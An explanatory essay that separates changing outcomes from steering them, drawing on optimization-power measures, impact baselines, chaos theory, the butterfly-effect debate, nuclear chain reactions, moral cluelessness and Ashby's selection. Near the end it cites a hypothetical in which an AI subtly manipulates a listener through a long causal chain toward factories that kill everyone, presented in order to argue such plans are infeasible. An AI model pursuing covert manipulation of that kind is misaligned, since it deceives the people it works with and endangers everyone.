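# When counterfactual impact and targeted optimization come apart

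## What is the difference between changing the future and steering it?

A system has *counterfactual impact* to the extent that things turn out differently than they would have if it had been absent or done something else. It carries out *targeted optimization* to the extent that it moves things toward a particular small set of results, or up a particular ranking of results. An engineer who builds a bridge does both, because the bridge wouldn't exist without her and she meant to build it. Because the two so often go together, people infer one from the other, taking a large effect as a sign of a powerful agent or a small effect as a sign of a weak one.

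The distinction between changing the future and steering it belongs to agent foundations, the theoretical field that tries to define agents, goals and optimization precisely. It also comes up in the philosophy of causation. The two ideas are easy to confuse. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, a short online essay, raises the question of whether an asteroid performs optimization, and a commenter answers that it does, because the collision would not have happened without the asteroid. The premise is true, but it shows only that the asteroid changed the future. Steering would require something about the asteroid to favour a collision over the other paths it might have taken, and almost certainly nothing did.

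### Outcomes, baselines and rankings

An *outcome* is one of the ways things could turn out, at whatever level of detail the question needs, such as heads or tails, or a storm or no storm in Texas on Tuesday. To say that a system changed the outcome, we need a *baseline* to compare against. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. Nobody knows exactly how that world would go, so the paper describes it with a probability distribution over possible worlds, conditional on the AI staying off. The *default distribution* is the set of probabilities that outcomes have under the baseline.

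The choice of baseline can change whether a system counts as having had an effect. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) treat this choice as separate from how to measure distance from the baseline, which any definition of impact must also specify. In one of their simulated rooms, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. If an agent crosses the room without touching the belt, the sushi is still gone at the end, so the agent seems to have had an effect when the final state is compared with the *starting state*. But the sushi would also be gone under *inaction*, the baseline in which the agent does nothing throughout, so that comparison shows no effect on the sushi.

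Their third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, compares the actual world with one where the agent did everything the same except for its last action. Suppose the agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt that would have destroyed it. Under the plain inaction baseline, the intact vase counts as a difference from then on, because it would have been broken if the agent had never acted. Under stepwise inaction, the rescue counts only once, when it happens, because afterward the vase would stay intact even if the agent skipped an action.

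Measuring how much a system changed the future requires only outcomes and a baseline. Steering also requires a *ranking* of those outcomes from best to worst. "Best" has no moral meaning here. In natural selection, for example, more efficient replicators rank higher, and no mind needs to prefer them.

### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, proposed the best-known measure of steering in two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. He starts from the idea that an optimizer hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. Almost none of the ways to arrange the roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms in a Toyota Corolla would make a car. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he imagines jumbling a car's parts at random, which would change nearly everything about the car but almost never produce even a wheeled cart.

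*Optimization power* measures how small the target is, in bits. It is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the fraction of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred. Each further bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes, in which a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, a fraction of 1/4. The reciprocal is 4, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the system has achieved 2 bits of optimization. Achieving the best outcome would have counted as 3 bits, and achieving the worst as 0, because all eight outcomes are at least as good as the worst.

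Plain counting works when the outcomes are equally likely. When they are not, the default distribution takes over:

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

The probability inside the logarithm is the chance that things would have gone this well anyway. Yudkowsky describes the whole quantity as how surprised we would be by the result if we assumed no optimization process was present.

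This measure doesn't count changes that don't move the outcome up or down the ranking. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch in an unknown setting that will decide whether the world survives. Forcing it to the safe setting counts as one bit of optimization. The second law of thermodynamics requires that one bit of entropy be dumped somewhere else, for instance as a photon radiated into empty space. The photon is as real a physical change as the switch, but it doesn't count because it affects nothing the ranking depends on.

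The ranking therefore should not be derived from the outcome itself. Thirty coin tosses produce some random-looking string, and if a ranking puts exactly that string first, the tosses score 30 bits. Any result could be made to look like skilled optimization this way. Yudkowsky's reply is that a ranking must help with prediction, meaning that knowing what a mind wants and how capable it is should shorten the description of what one observes afterwards. A ranking made up to fit thirty tosses does not help predict the next thirty.

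The default distribution is harder to specify. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a person's score for getting one depends heavily on the surroundings. The default can account for the surroundings, but the commenter thinks finding the right default is essentially the entire problem.

An example of Yudkowsky's raises a related difficulty. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know, and he can predict that they will arrive but not which turns they will take. The natural baseline is for the friend to turn at random at every intersection. A comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, quotes an objection to this baseline. Yudkowsky knows his friend is competent, so he already expects to reach the airport whichever route they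 take. To get the random baseline, he must remove the friend's competence from his model of the world and keep everything else, which requires him to know already where the agent is. The objection seems right, and it means the measure can only be used to grade a suspected optimizer, not to find one.

### A world with eight outcomes

In a toy world, we can stipulate the default. Suppose a wheel has eight slots, ranked from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), and stops at each with probability 1/8 when left alone. We then add one system at a time.

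The *scatterer* spins the wheel again after it stops, whatever the result. The *steerer* turns the wheel to slot 1, wherever it stopped. The *backup steerer* does the same, but another controller would have turned the wheel to slot 1 in its absence, so its baseline is a wheel that always ends at slot 1.

The scatterer and the steerer each change the outcome with probability 7/8, and the backup never changes it. With the scatterer, the slot where the wheel first stopped and the slot where it ends up are independent, which gives 64 equally likely pairs. The two slots differ in 56 of these, or 7/8. With the steerer, the wheel always ends at slot 1, where it would have stopped anyway one time in eight, so the steerer changes the outcome the other seven times.

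Measured by impact, a blind respin therefore scores the same as perfect control, and a second perfect controller scores the same as a bystander who does nothing. This is a problem for any plan to measure optimization by the size of a system's effects. *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012), for example, suggests taking metrics designed for reducing impact and using them in reverse.

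Yudkowsky's measure gives the steerer 3 bits on every run, but the scatterer also scores 3 bits by luck in one run out of eight. A single good result therefore can't show whether anything steered, which is why *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) lists "steering not luck" among its requirements for a measure of power. Even a fairly improbable success can be evidence that no optimizer was at work. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* observed that this is true of a 10-bit result if any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits.

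### What happens, and how likely it was

The tie between the scatterer and the steerer depends on measuring impact by comparing the outcome that occurred with the one that would have occurred otherwise. Impact can also be measured by comparing how likely each outcome is with the system in place with how likely it was by default. A simple score for this kind of change is the total increase in probability across the outcomes that became more likely.

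The scatterer scores 0 on the second reading because every slot has probability 1/8 both before and after the respin. The steerer raises the probability of slot 1 from 1/8 to 1, a gain of 7/8. The backup produces no gain because slot 1 was already certain.

| System | Chance that the actual outcome changes | Change in the probabilities of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterer | 7/8 | 0 |
| Steerer | 7/8 | 7/8 |
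| Backup steerer | 0 | 0 |

The two readings can differ even more. A device that always nudged the wheel one slot further, going from slot 8 back to slot 1, would change the outcome every time but leave each slot with a 1/8 chance.

Park (2025), in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, finds the same split outside toy worlds. Suppose a butterfly flaps its wings and, much later, a tornado strikes Texas. Park argues that without the flap, that tornado very probably would not have occurred. Yet the tornado was equally probable with or without the flap, because altering the distant past of a chaotic system is like rolling the dice again. In a simpler example, someone who could toss either a penny or a nickel picks the penny and gets heads. The nickel might well have come up tails, but the choice of coin did not change the odds of heads. Theories that require a cause to raise the probability of its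 effect deny that the flap caused the tornado, while some counterfactual theories affirm it. Park concludes that the ordinary notion of causation leaves the answer indeterminate. Without settling that dispute, someone interested in impact can report both the probability that the outcome would have been different without the action and how much the action changed the outcome's probability.

Both readings are needed because a zero on the second can arise in different ways, which the first distinguishes. Park contrasts the butterfly with a man who sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down. The sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability because the tornado would happen regardless of whether or how he sneezed. Many tiny variations in the butterfly's behavior would have stopped the tornado, but they are spread so evenly between flapping and not flapping that the flap doesn't make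 the tornado more or less likely overall.

Neither reading separates the backup steerer from the sneeze, because both score 0 on each. Adding a ranking does not help as long as the baseline includes the other controller. *The optimization toolbox* (Altair, 2023) defines "counterfactual optimization" as the actual climb up the ranking minus the average climb. With that baseline, it would also give the backup a score of 0. To distinguish the backup, a skilled controller, from John, who only has a cold, one would have to ask what each would do if the first controller failed.

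A high score on both readings doesn't prove steering either. A brick jammed into the wheel so that the wheel always stops at slot 5 changes the actual outcome in 7 cases of 8 and moves 7/8 of the probability, just as the steerer does. On the stipulated ranking, though, slot 5 is worth only about 0.7 bits, since five of the eight outcomes are at least as good. Ranking slot 5 first would give the brick the full 3 bits, but there is no need to say the brick *wants* slot 5 when one can just say that the wheel always stops there. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a coin that always lands heads.

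### Impact and aim in everyday life

Ordinary life has examples of all four combinations of high or low impact, with or without a target. In *Chaos and cause*, Van Aken mentions a missed train that leads to an unexpected encounter and so to a different life. Nobody missed the train in order to have the encounter. A friend driving someone to the airport, however, chooses every turn in order to get there. The drive determines whether the passenger catches the flight if there is no other way to get there, but changes very little if taxis are waiting outside the door, even though the friend drives with the same skill.

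A student may work for years so that there will be one more doctor, and succeed at every stage, without changing the number of doctors. Nixon (2019) notes in *Counterfactual Value* that medical schools cap their admissions, so a student who gets in displaces the last applicant who would otherwise have had the place. The student has little impact on the number of doctors, but does change who becomes a doctor and perhaps how good that doctor is.

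The table uses the first reading of impact, which is change in what actually happens. On the second reading, the missed train would move to the low-impact column, assuming the later train was no more likely than the earlier one to lead to a life-changing meeting with a stranger.

| | High impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | A friend drives someone to the airport when there is no other way to get there | A student becomes a doctor in a place that the next applicant would have filled |
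| **Not targeted** | A missed train leads to a chance encounter that changes a life | A man sneezes in London as a tornado is about to touch down in Texas |

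## How can something change a great deal while aiming at nothing?

A small event can have a large effect when it feeds into an *amplifier*, a process that turns small differences in its input into large differences in its output. The atmosphere and a bomb are both amplifiers, and neither needs to aim at anything. A small disturbance to the atmosphere may change which storms occur without making storms more common, whereas a spark in a bomb makes rubble far more likely.

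### The doubling map

The simplest amplifier of the atmospheric kind is a rule of arithmetic. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and keep only the fractional part. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), then 0.4. Mathematicians call the rule the *doubling map*:

$$x \mapsto 2x \bmod 1$$

Binary notation makes it easy to see what the rule does. The first digit after the point is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and keeping only the fractional part discards the digit that crosses the point. Here are two starting numbers that differ only in their fourth digit:

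| Steps | First number | Second number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0110 (0.375) | 0.0111 (0.4375) | 1/16 |
| 1 | 0.110 (0.75) | 0.111 (0.875) | 1/8 |
| 2 | 0.10 (0.5) | 0.11 (0.75) | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.0 (0) | 0.1 (0.5) | 1/2 |

Suppose the two numbers differ only in their 40th digit. They start about one part in a trillion apart, since 2<sup>-40</sup> is roughly 0.0000000000009. After 39 steps, the 40th digit is the leading digit, which determines whether the number lies in the lower or upper half of the range. The rule has no bias toward either half, because it moves a 0 and a 1 in the same way.

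One step later, the map discards that digit and the two numbers are equal again. A physical disturbance would normally change the later digits too, so the difference would last.

This growth of small differences is called *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*, and it is the best-known feature of chaos. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the standard formula for how long it takes an initial error δ₀ to grow to a size Δ:

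$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Here λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is the rate at which small errors grow. For the doubling map λ is ln 2, and an error of 2<sup>-40</sup> takes 39 steps to reach 1/2. Learning one more binary digit of the starting number extends a prediction by only one step.

### Mixing

Suppose someone knows only that the starting number begins 0.011, so it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.375 and 0.5. Three steps remove the known digits, and the number is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The same is true for any other first three digits, so the chance of finding the number in the lowest thousandth of the range after three steps is always 1/1000.

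This second feature of chaos is *mixing*. Take any broad event A at the start and any broad event B at a later time t. Park gives the condition as:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P(B_t \mid A_0) = P(B)$$

Once enough time has passed, knowing that A happened doesn't help us predict whether B will. A drop of ink in a glass of water, for example, ends up spread through the whole glass wherever it went in. This holds even if the initial probabilities are uneven, as long as nobody has tailored them in very fine detail to a particular result.

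A system can have both sensitive dependence, which makes nearby states diverge, and mixing, which makes different probability distributions over states converge. The doubling map shows both if we let the binary digits of its starting number describe a toy world. The first 39 digits describe the atmosphere without a certain butterfly. The 40th is 1 if the butterfly flaps and 0 if it doesn't, and the later digits describe exactly how it flaps or sits still. A "tornado" occurs if the number is below 1/1024 after 50 steps, which requires digits 51 to 60 of the starting number all to be 0.

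The chance of a tornado is 1/1024 whether or not the butterfly flaps. But suppose the butterfly flapped and the tornado occurred. If the butterfly had not flapped, it would have sat still in some particular way, with its own digits from the 41st onward. The chance of those digits including the right ten zeros is only 1/1024, so the tornado almost certainly would not have occurred.

### The flap, the tornado and the sneeze

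Park makes the same argument about real weather, assuming it is deterministic and at least approximately chaotic. Park first holds the rest of the atmosphere exactly as it was and considers all the slightly different ways the butterfly could have flapped or not flapped. Each either leads to a tornado or doesn't. Park pictures the ways of flapping as one cookie and the ways of not flapping as another. The sprinkles in each cookie are the states that lead to a tornado, and they are tiny, numerous and scattered at random.

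Sprinkles make up the same proportion of each cookie, so flapping does not change the tornado's probability. The philosopher Barry Loewer described the butterfly effect as a flap changing the probability of a storm. Park replies that the mathematics of chaos rules out this interpretation.

A tornado at a particular place and time is very rare, so sprinkles take up very little of either cookie. If the butterfly had not flapped, the atmosphere would have started somewhere in the second cookie, almost certainly in plain dough, and the tornado very probably would not have occurred.

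Park answers the objection that "very probably would not" is weaker than "would not" by arguing that we hardly ever hold everyday claims to the stricter standard. We say that an ice cube left on the counter would melt, although physics allows a tiny proportion of cases in which it would get colder. If such claims had to hold in every case, almost all of them would be false.

This argument relies heavily on the outcome being rare. Park also considers sunshine over a patch of the Mojave desert, which is very likely on any given day. Had the butterfly not flapped, the sun would very probably have shone there anyway. But a few of the ways it could have not flapped would have led to clouds, and Park calls this weaker relation *counterfactual sensitivity*. In a chaotic system, nearly every later event is sensitive in this way to nearly every event in the distant past.

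A measure of impact based on what would otherwise have happened does not reliably distinguish a butterfly from a head of state, because with enough time, almost anything either of them did would have the same effect on a particular tornado.

If a man in London sneezes just before a tornado touches down, the tornado would have come whether or not he sneezed. A butterfly's flap, by contrast, can determine whether a tornado comes. Someone who knew only that an event was uncorrelated with tornadoes could not tell whether it was like the sneeze or like the flap.

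### Does the flap cause the tornado?

On theories that require a cause to raise the probability of its effect, the flap did not cause the tornado. Park rejects one possible way to avoid this result, which is to compare the *exact* flap that occurred, which made the tornado certain, with not flapping in general, which would have made it very unlikely. The same method gives absurd results elsewhere. If someone rides a motorcycle to work instead of taking the safer bus and arrives unharmed, the exact ride was certain to end safely, so the method implies that the motorcycle made the journey safer.

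Theories based on counterfactuals more readily count the butterfly's flap as a cause of the tornado. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If it is enough that the second very probably would not have happened, the flap caused the tornado. In 2000 he proposed a test based on influence, which he compared to wiggling one part of a complicated machine to see what else wiggles. A change in any part of the atmosphere eventually affects all of it, so on this test practically every weather event is connected to every much later one.

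Park tries to explain the disagreement by asking what the concept of causation is for. On the *manipulationist* view developed by the philosopher James Woodward, we need the concept to find out how to bring things about. The flap is useless for that purpose because choosing whether a butterfly flaps doesn't shift the odds of a tornado. Choosing exactly how it flaps would work only for someone who had impossibly fine control and could predict where each flap would lead.

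Even tiny outside influences would upset such a plan. Park cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about two oxygen atoms colliding repeatedly in a closed container. By the 56th collision, the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe would noticeably change where they meet.

Park concludes that "cause" here may mean either that one event depends on another or that the dependence is predictable enough for someone to use. In ordinary cases the two go together, so people have never had to choose between these meanings. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026) similarly argue in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?* that where the world lacks the features causal reasoning relies on, our causal concepts are unsuited to judging whether causal claims are true. But Woodward ties causation to manipulation alone, whereas Park treats it as a mix of criteria, none of which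 takes priority.

Tracing the chain of events from the flap to the tornado doesn't settle the question either. Each state of the weather makes the next one likely over a short enough interval. But the further back one starts, the more precisely one must specify the state that makes the tornado likely. If the same broad weather pattern recurred, unnoticed differences would almost certainly lead to a different outcome.

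Whichever meaning one prefers, the flap doesn't steer, because it makes no broad kind of weather more likely.

### What Lorenz claimed

The butterfly became famous through *Predictability*, a talk that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave in December 1972 (Lorenz, 1972). Lorenz pointed out that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can help to generate a tornado, so can every other flap by every other butterfly, as can the activities of much more powerful creatures, including humans. And if a flap can generate a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He proposed that tiny disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur and at most change the order in which weather events occur.

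It is hard to test whether they can do even that, because nobody who disturbs the atmosphere can see what it would have done undisturbed. Meteorologists instead run a computer simulation twice from slightly different starting points and track how the runs diverge. Lorenz reported that small errors in the broad weather pattern double in about three days, while errors in fine details, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less. After a day or so, the fine errors also produce errors in the broad pattern, although Lorenz considered this result less firmly established.

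He left the question in his title unanswered. Simulations at the time were poor at showing how a disturbance spreads from one small spot, and he thought the influence of a flap in Brazil might not be able to cross the equator. He also mentioned an unconfirmed hypothesis that the influence would spread in turbulent air but not in calm air.

Lorenz's 1972 talk drew on his 1969 paper about flows with motion at many scales, such as small eddies inside clouds inside storms. In that paper, he proposed that prediction fails after a fixed time, however small the initial error. Popular accounts usually trace the butterfly effect to a simpler model that Lorenz published in 1963, with only three equations. The physicist Tim Palmer argues in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that this is a mistake. In the 1963 model, as in the doubling map, one can predict as far ahead as one likes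 by making the initial error small enough.

Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent smaller motions, but errors in those motions grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of 7 days. The next halving adds a quarter of 7 days, and the total never exceeds

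$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

Only an initial error of exactly zero could allow prediction beyond the limit. Palmer adds that nobody knows whether the full equations of fluid motion have such a limit.

The formulas that Valadão and colleagues give for turbulence imply that better measurement could help prediction very little. In a wind of 10 metres per second with eddies up to a kilometre across, the largest eddies take about 100 seconds to turn over. Errors too small to noticeably affect even the smallest eddies grow at a rate λ of roughly 300 per second, about 30,000 times the turnover rate of the largest eddies. Making such an error a thousand times smaller would extend the prediction by only about two hundredths of a second.

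### Could a real butterfly do it?

In *Butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer's article, the atmospheric scientists Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argued that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction within the air would absorb the flap. Pielke writes in *Can a Butterfly in Brazil Really Cause a Tornado in Texas?* that friction dominates at scales of about 0.1 to 10 millimetres. The flap moves air at a scale close to 10 millimetres, so almost all of its motion should quickly turn into heat. A thunderstorm in Brazil is large enough that friction doesn't absorb its motion this way, and it can affect weather far away.

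Palmer (2024), in a response also titled *Butterfly effects*, called their model plausible but heuristic. He pointed to recent work suggesting that large flows may be sensitive even to the motions of individual molecules. If so, turning the flap into heat would not erase its influence, because heat is the motion of molecules, which would now be moving differently.

The two sides still had not agreed a year later. In *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon—but not how you think*, Campbell (2025) quotes Pielke's answer as "a categorical NO". But she also reports that his co-author, Shen, noted that leading experts agree nobody has proved or disproved the idea.

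In *Growth of small localized perturbations in Surface Quasi-Geostrophic turbulence*, Valadão, Cencini and colleagues (2026) added tiny disturbances to simulations of a simplified two-dimensional flow used to study the atmosphere and oceans. Friction typically weakened a very small disturbance before it began to grow exponentially. A disturbance inside a vortex tended to stay trapped there and take longer to recover, while one between vortices was usually stretched out and amplified sooner. Lorenz's hypothesis about turbulent and calm air may therefore be too simple, since a disturbance's growth depends on its location even within turbulent air.

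The other simulations, in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, used a *shell model*, which represents motion at different scales but not at different places. Valadão and colleagues found that a disturbance below the scale at which friction dominates could weaken by several orders of magnitude before growing again. They conclude that the literal butterfly effect is possible in theory, as long as the deterministic equations hold. But the disturbance may first become too weak to distinguish from the random motion of molecules.

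The dispute doesn't affect Lorenz's claim about frequency, because flapping doesn't make tornadoes more common on either view. If Pielke is right, the flap, like the sneeze, makes no difference to the tornado, but if Palmer is right, it may determine whether that tornado occurs.

### Bombs

A bomb works differently, because it multiplies a quantity and pushes events in one direction. In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average two of these split other nuclei, one split leads to 2, then 4, then 8. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> nuclei, and about 80 doublings would split nearly all of them. Each doubling takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all of this would take less than a millionth of a second.

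Half of the splits would happen in the last doubling and about 99% in the last seven doublings. (A real bomb blows itself apart before it uses all its fuel.) If each split instead led to only 0.9 further splits on average, the reaction would die out, and even a thousand initial splits would dwindle to fewer than one per round after 80 rounds. The size of the explosion therefore depends on how much fuel there is and how it is arranged, and hardly at all on which nucleus splits first.

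In a similar example from an old proverb, the loss of a horseshoe nail leads to the loss of a horse, a rider, a battle and finally a kingdom. Campbell reports Shen's view that Lorenz thought the proverb was a better illustration of simple instability than of chaos, because no later small event reverses the loss. A missing nail makes defeat more likely, just as a spark makes an explosion more likely, but a butterfly is as likely to prevent a tornado as to cause one.

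A bomb therefore has a large impact under both readings that applied to the wheel. It changes what happens to a building and makes rubble much more likely, but where each piece of the building will land is unpredictable.

The general result is easier to predict because of *coarse-graining*, which means grouping detailed states into broader classes and ignoring differences within a class. Suppose an explosion throws out 1,000 fragments, and each is equally likely to land left or right of a line, independently of the others. Any exact pattern of lefts and rights has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>. But the chance that between 450 and 550 fragments land on the left is more than 99.8%, because an enormous number of patterns fit that description.

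An explosion predictably leaves rubble because bricks can form a heap in vastly more ways than they can form a house. A small shift in one brick before the explosion might change the whole arrangement of the heap, but the result would still be a heap. Similarly, Park notes that a gas reliably settles into equilibrium, despite the chaotic motion of its molecules, because equilibrium states make up an overwhelming share of the states available to it.

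This explanation doesn't require the bomb to have a goal, although rubble might count as its target if a target is whatever state a system reliably ends up in. Someone may have aimed the bomb at the building, but an accidental explosion would be just as destructive.

### Do unforeseeable consequences cancel out?

In moral philosophy, a version of the butterfly problem arises for *consequentialism*, the view that what we ought to do depends on the consequences of our actions. Suppose a driver stops to let a pedestrian cross. The delay slightly changes when other people get home, which may eventually change which children they conceive, and so who lives in every later generation. These effects could matter far more than the courtesy, and the driver can't foresee any of them.

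In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* that such ignorance is fatal to consequentialism. A later essay with the same title sets out his argument roughly as follows. We have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be, so we have no idea what reasons consequentialism gives us. An adequate ethical theory must be able to guide us, so consequentialism is not adequate.

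The usual reply is that we should judge an action by its *expected value*, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Say that stopping has a foreseeable benefit of 1, and that its unforeseeable effects are equally likely to be 1,000 better or 1,000 worse than those of driving on. The expected benefit is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1000) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1000) = 1$$

The driver should therefore stop, even though the unforeseeable effects cancel only in expectation. Stopping will turn out either 1,001 better or 999 worse, and half the time it will be the wrong choice in hindsight. That is no reason to drive on, because driving on is no more likely to lead to the better future.

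Another reply in the essay doesn't depend on this calculation. Even if we couldn't tell which actions have the best consequences, those consequences might still be what matters. On this view, Lenman's argument would show that ethics is hard to follow, not that consequentialism is false.

The expected-value reply has to justify giving the good and bad possibilities equal weight. The traditional justification is the *principle of indifference*, which here means treating unforeseeable consequences as cancelling each other out. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that we can't defend the principle independently, but argues that we can't do without it, because anyone making a practical decision, whatever their moral theory, has to set aside consequences they can't foresee. *Clues for Consequentialists* instead makes the statistical argument that we have good reason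 to think certain *patterns* of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't follow the effects of a single act.

Mixing would give us a firmer reason than ignorance to expect long-term effects to cancel. If stopping and driving on led to the same probabilities for every broad kind of distant future, their long-term effects would have equal expected value. But nobody has shown that human history mixes in this way. Some actions have effects that keep pushing in one direction, as a bomb's do, and these need not cancel even if we don't know the direction.

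*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) distinguishes *simple* from *complex* cluelessness. The driver's case is simple, because for every story in which stopping leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which driving on does. Greaves argues, against Lenman, that indifference between such stories is reasonable and that simple cluelessness is not a problem.

In complex cases we have specific reasons to expect lasting effects, but they point in different directions and we don't know how to weigh them. A programme that saves children's lives might make a future population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children, and either change could be good or bad. Assigning equal probabilities would be arbitrary, like calling a coin fair because we don't know which way it is biased. A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between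 simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. If so, appealing to indifference may not be enough to defend the driver at the crossing either.

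## When a chooser is joined to an amplifier, which part does the optimizing?

A butterfly doesn't steer the weather when it flaps its wings, but suppose someone could choose each flap using forecasts of its effects on the weather. The atmosphere would still supply nearly all the energy, but storms would go where that person wanted them. This joins an amplifier, the atmosphere, to a *selector*, a process that picks among possible inputs or actions based on their outcomes.

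The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby analysed a pairing of this kind in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). He argued that solving a problem is a matter of selection, because candidate answers are easy to produce. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50, about 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, with their bounces left and right read as binary digits, produce this sequence more than 100,000 times a second. They produce false equations just as often, because nothing in the air selects the true ones.

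Ashby then considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can never outdo the designer. He replied that medieval engineers could have argued in the same way that no machine would ever multiply a worker's strength. Yet a stoker shoveling coal into a furnace keeps a factory running, because his small effort releases a much larger supply of energy. Selection can also work in two stages. Ashby wants a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

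Ashby had built a machine, the Homeostat, on this principle. Whenever its four needles were not stable at their central positions, it tried new internal settings from a random list of about 300,000 until they settled there. Ashby chose the stopping condition without foreseeing which settings would meet it.

The secretary and the Homeostat are themselves selectors because they eliminate most of the options open to them, whereas the atmosphere and the doubling map eliminate none.

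### Replacing one part at a time

We can find out what each part contributes by replacing the chooser with random choice and seeing what is lost. Then we put the chooser back and replace the amplifier.

When Ashby chooses between two plumbers and his secretary dials the number, she does most of the selecting. Suppose Green is the better plumber. If Ashby tosses a coin instead of choosing, she still reaches a plumber every time, and reaches Green half the time. If he chooses Green but she dials at random, she reaches Green once in 50,000 calls.

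The doubling map gives a different result. Suppose someone wants the number to be in the lower half of the range after 30 steps, and can flip the starting number's 31st binary digit, which becomes the leading digit by then. If a coin replaces this chooser, the number ends up in the lower half only half the time, as it would with no intervention. If we keep the chooser but replace the map with a rule that leaves numbers unchanged, the chooser still sets the 31st digit correctly, but the digit stays in place and flipping it changes the number by only about half a billionth.

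Replacing either the chooser or the map removes the full 1 bit of steering. We can't treat the two losses as shares of the credit, because they add up to 2 bits and there was only 1 to lose. But with the chooser replaced, the outcome still depends on the input and is equally likely to fall in either half, whereas with the map replaced, the chooser works as well as before but its choices no longer steer the outcome.

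The target depends on what the chooser wants, not on the map. If the chooser now prefers the upper half, the same doubling map will take the number there just as reliably. If we instead replace that map with one that triples, a chooser who understands the new rule can still reach the original target.

### The cost of aiming

The chooser makes only one decision, whether to flip the 31st binary digit, but to decide correctly it must know the digit's current value. An ordinary measurement narrows a number down to an interval, so it must be accurate to 31 binary digits to reveal the 31st, even though the first 30 have no effect on which half the number will end up in.

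Waiting makes the measurement easier and the nudge larger:

| Steps left | Size of the nudge | Binary digits to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1/2,147,483,648 | 31 |
| 20 | 1/2,097,152 | 21 |
| 10 | 1/2,048 | 11 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

An amplifier therefore reduces the force a chooser needs but increases the knowledge it needs. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses pinball to show how quickly that knowledge becomes impossible to get. If the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, neither a person nor any artificial intelligence can plan the next shot. The page also describes a story in which an AI slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with a remark, which leads through a long chain of events to factories that can kill everyone, and concludes that no intelligence could make the predictions such a plan needs.

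That argument works best against plans that must be set entirely in advance. A chooser who can keep measuring and correcting doesn't need to see very far ahead. AI Impacts accepts that the weather is partly controllable, but only by someone who adjusts the inputs daily.

### Controlling chaos

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke proposed a way to hold a chaotic system steady with small corrections. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, simulated their method on the *logistic map*, another simple rule that can produce chaos:

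$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

With r set to 3.7825, x varies unpredictably between 0 and 1. At one value, about 0.7356, x would stay the same from step to step, but it never settles there because each step multiplies a small deviation from that value by about −1.78. A value slightly too high is followed by one that is too low by a larger amount.

The controller does nothing until x falls between 0.725 and 0.745. It then changes r by seven times the error, upward if x is too high and downward if x is too low. This never alters r by more than about 2%, but each step multiplies the error by about −0.42, so the error shrinks. In the simulation, the controller started at step 50 and kept x near the target until step 150. When Touchette and Lloyd switched it off, the chaos returned at once.

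Chaos helps here by bringing x close to the target without a push, but the corrections must depend on where x is. In an earlier letter, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd point out that a controller without this information only disturbs the system.

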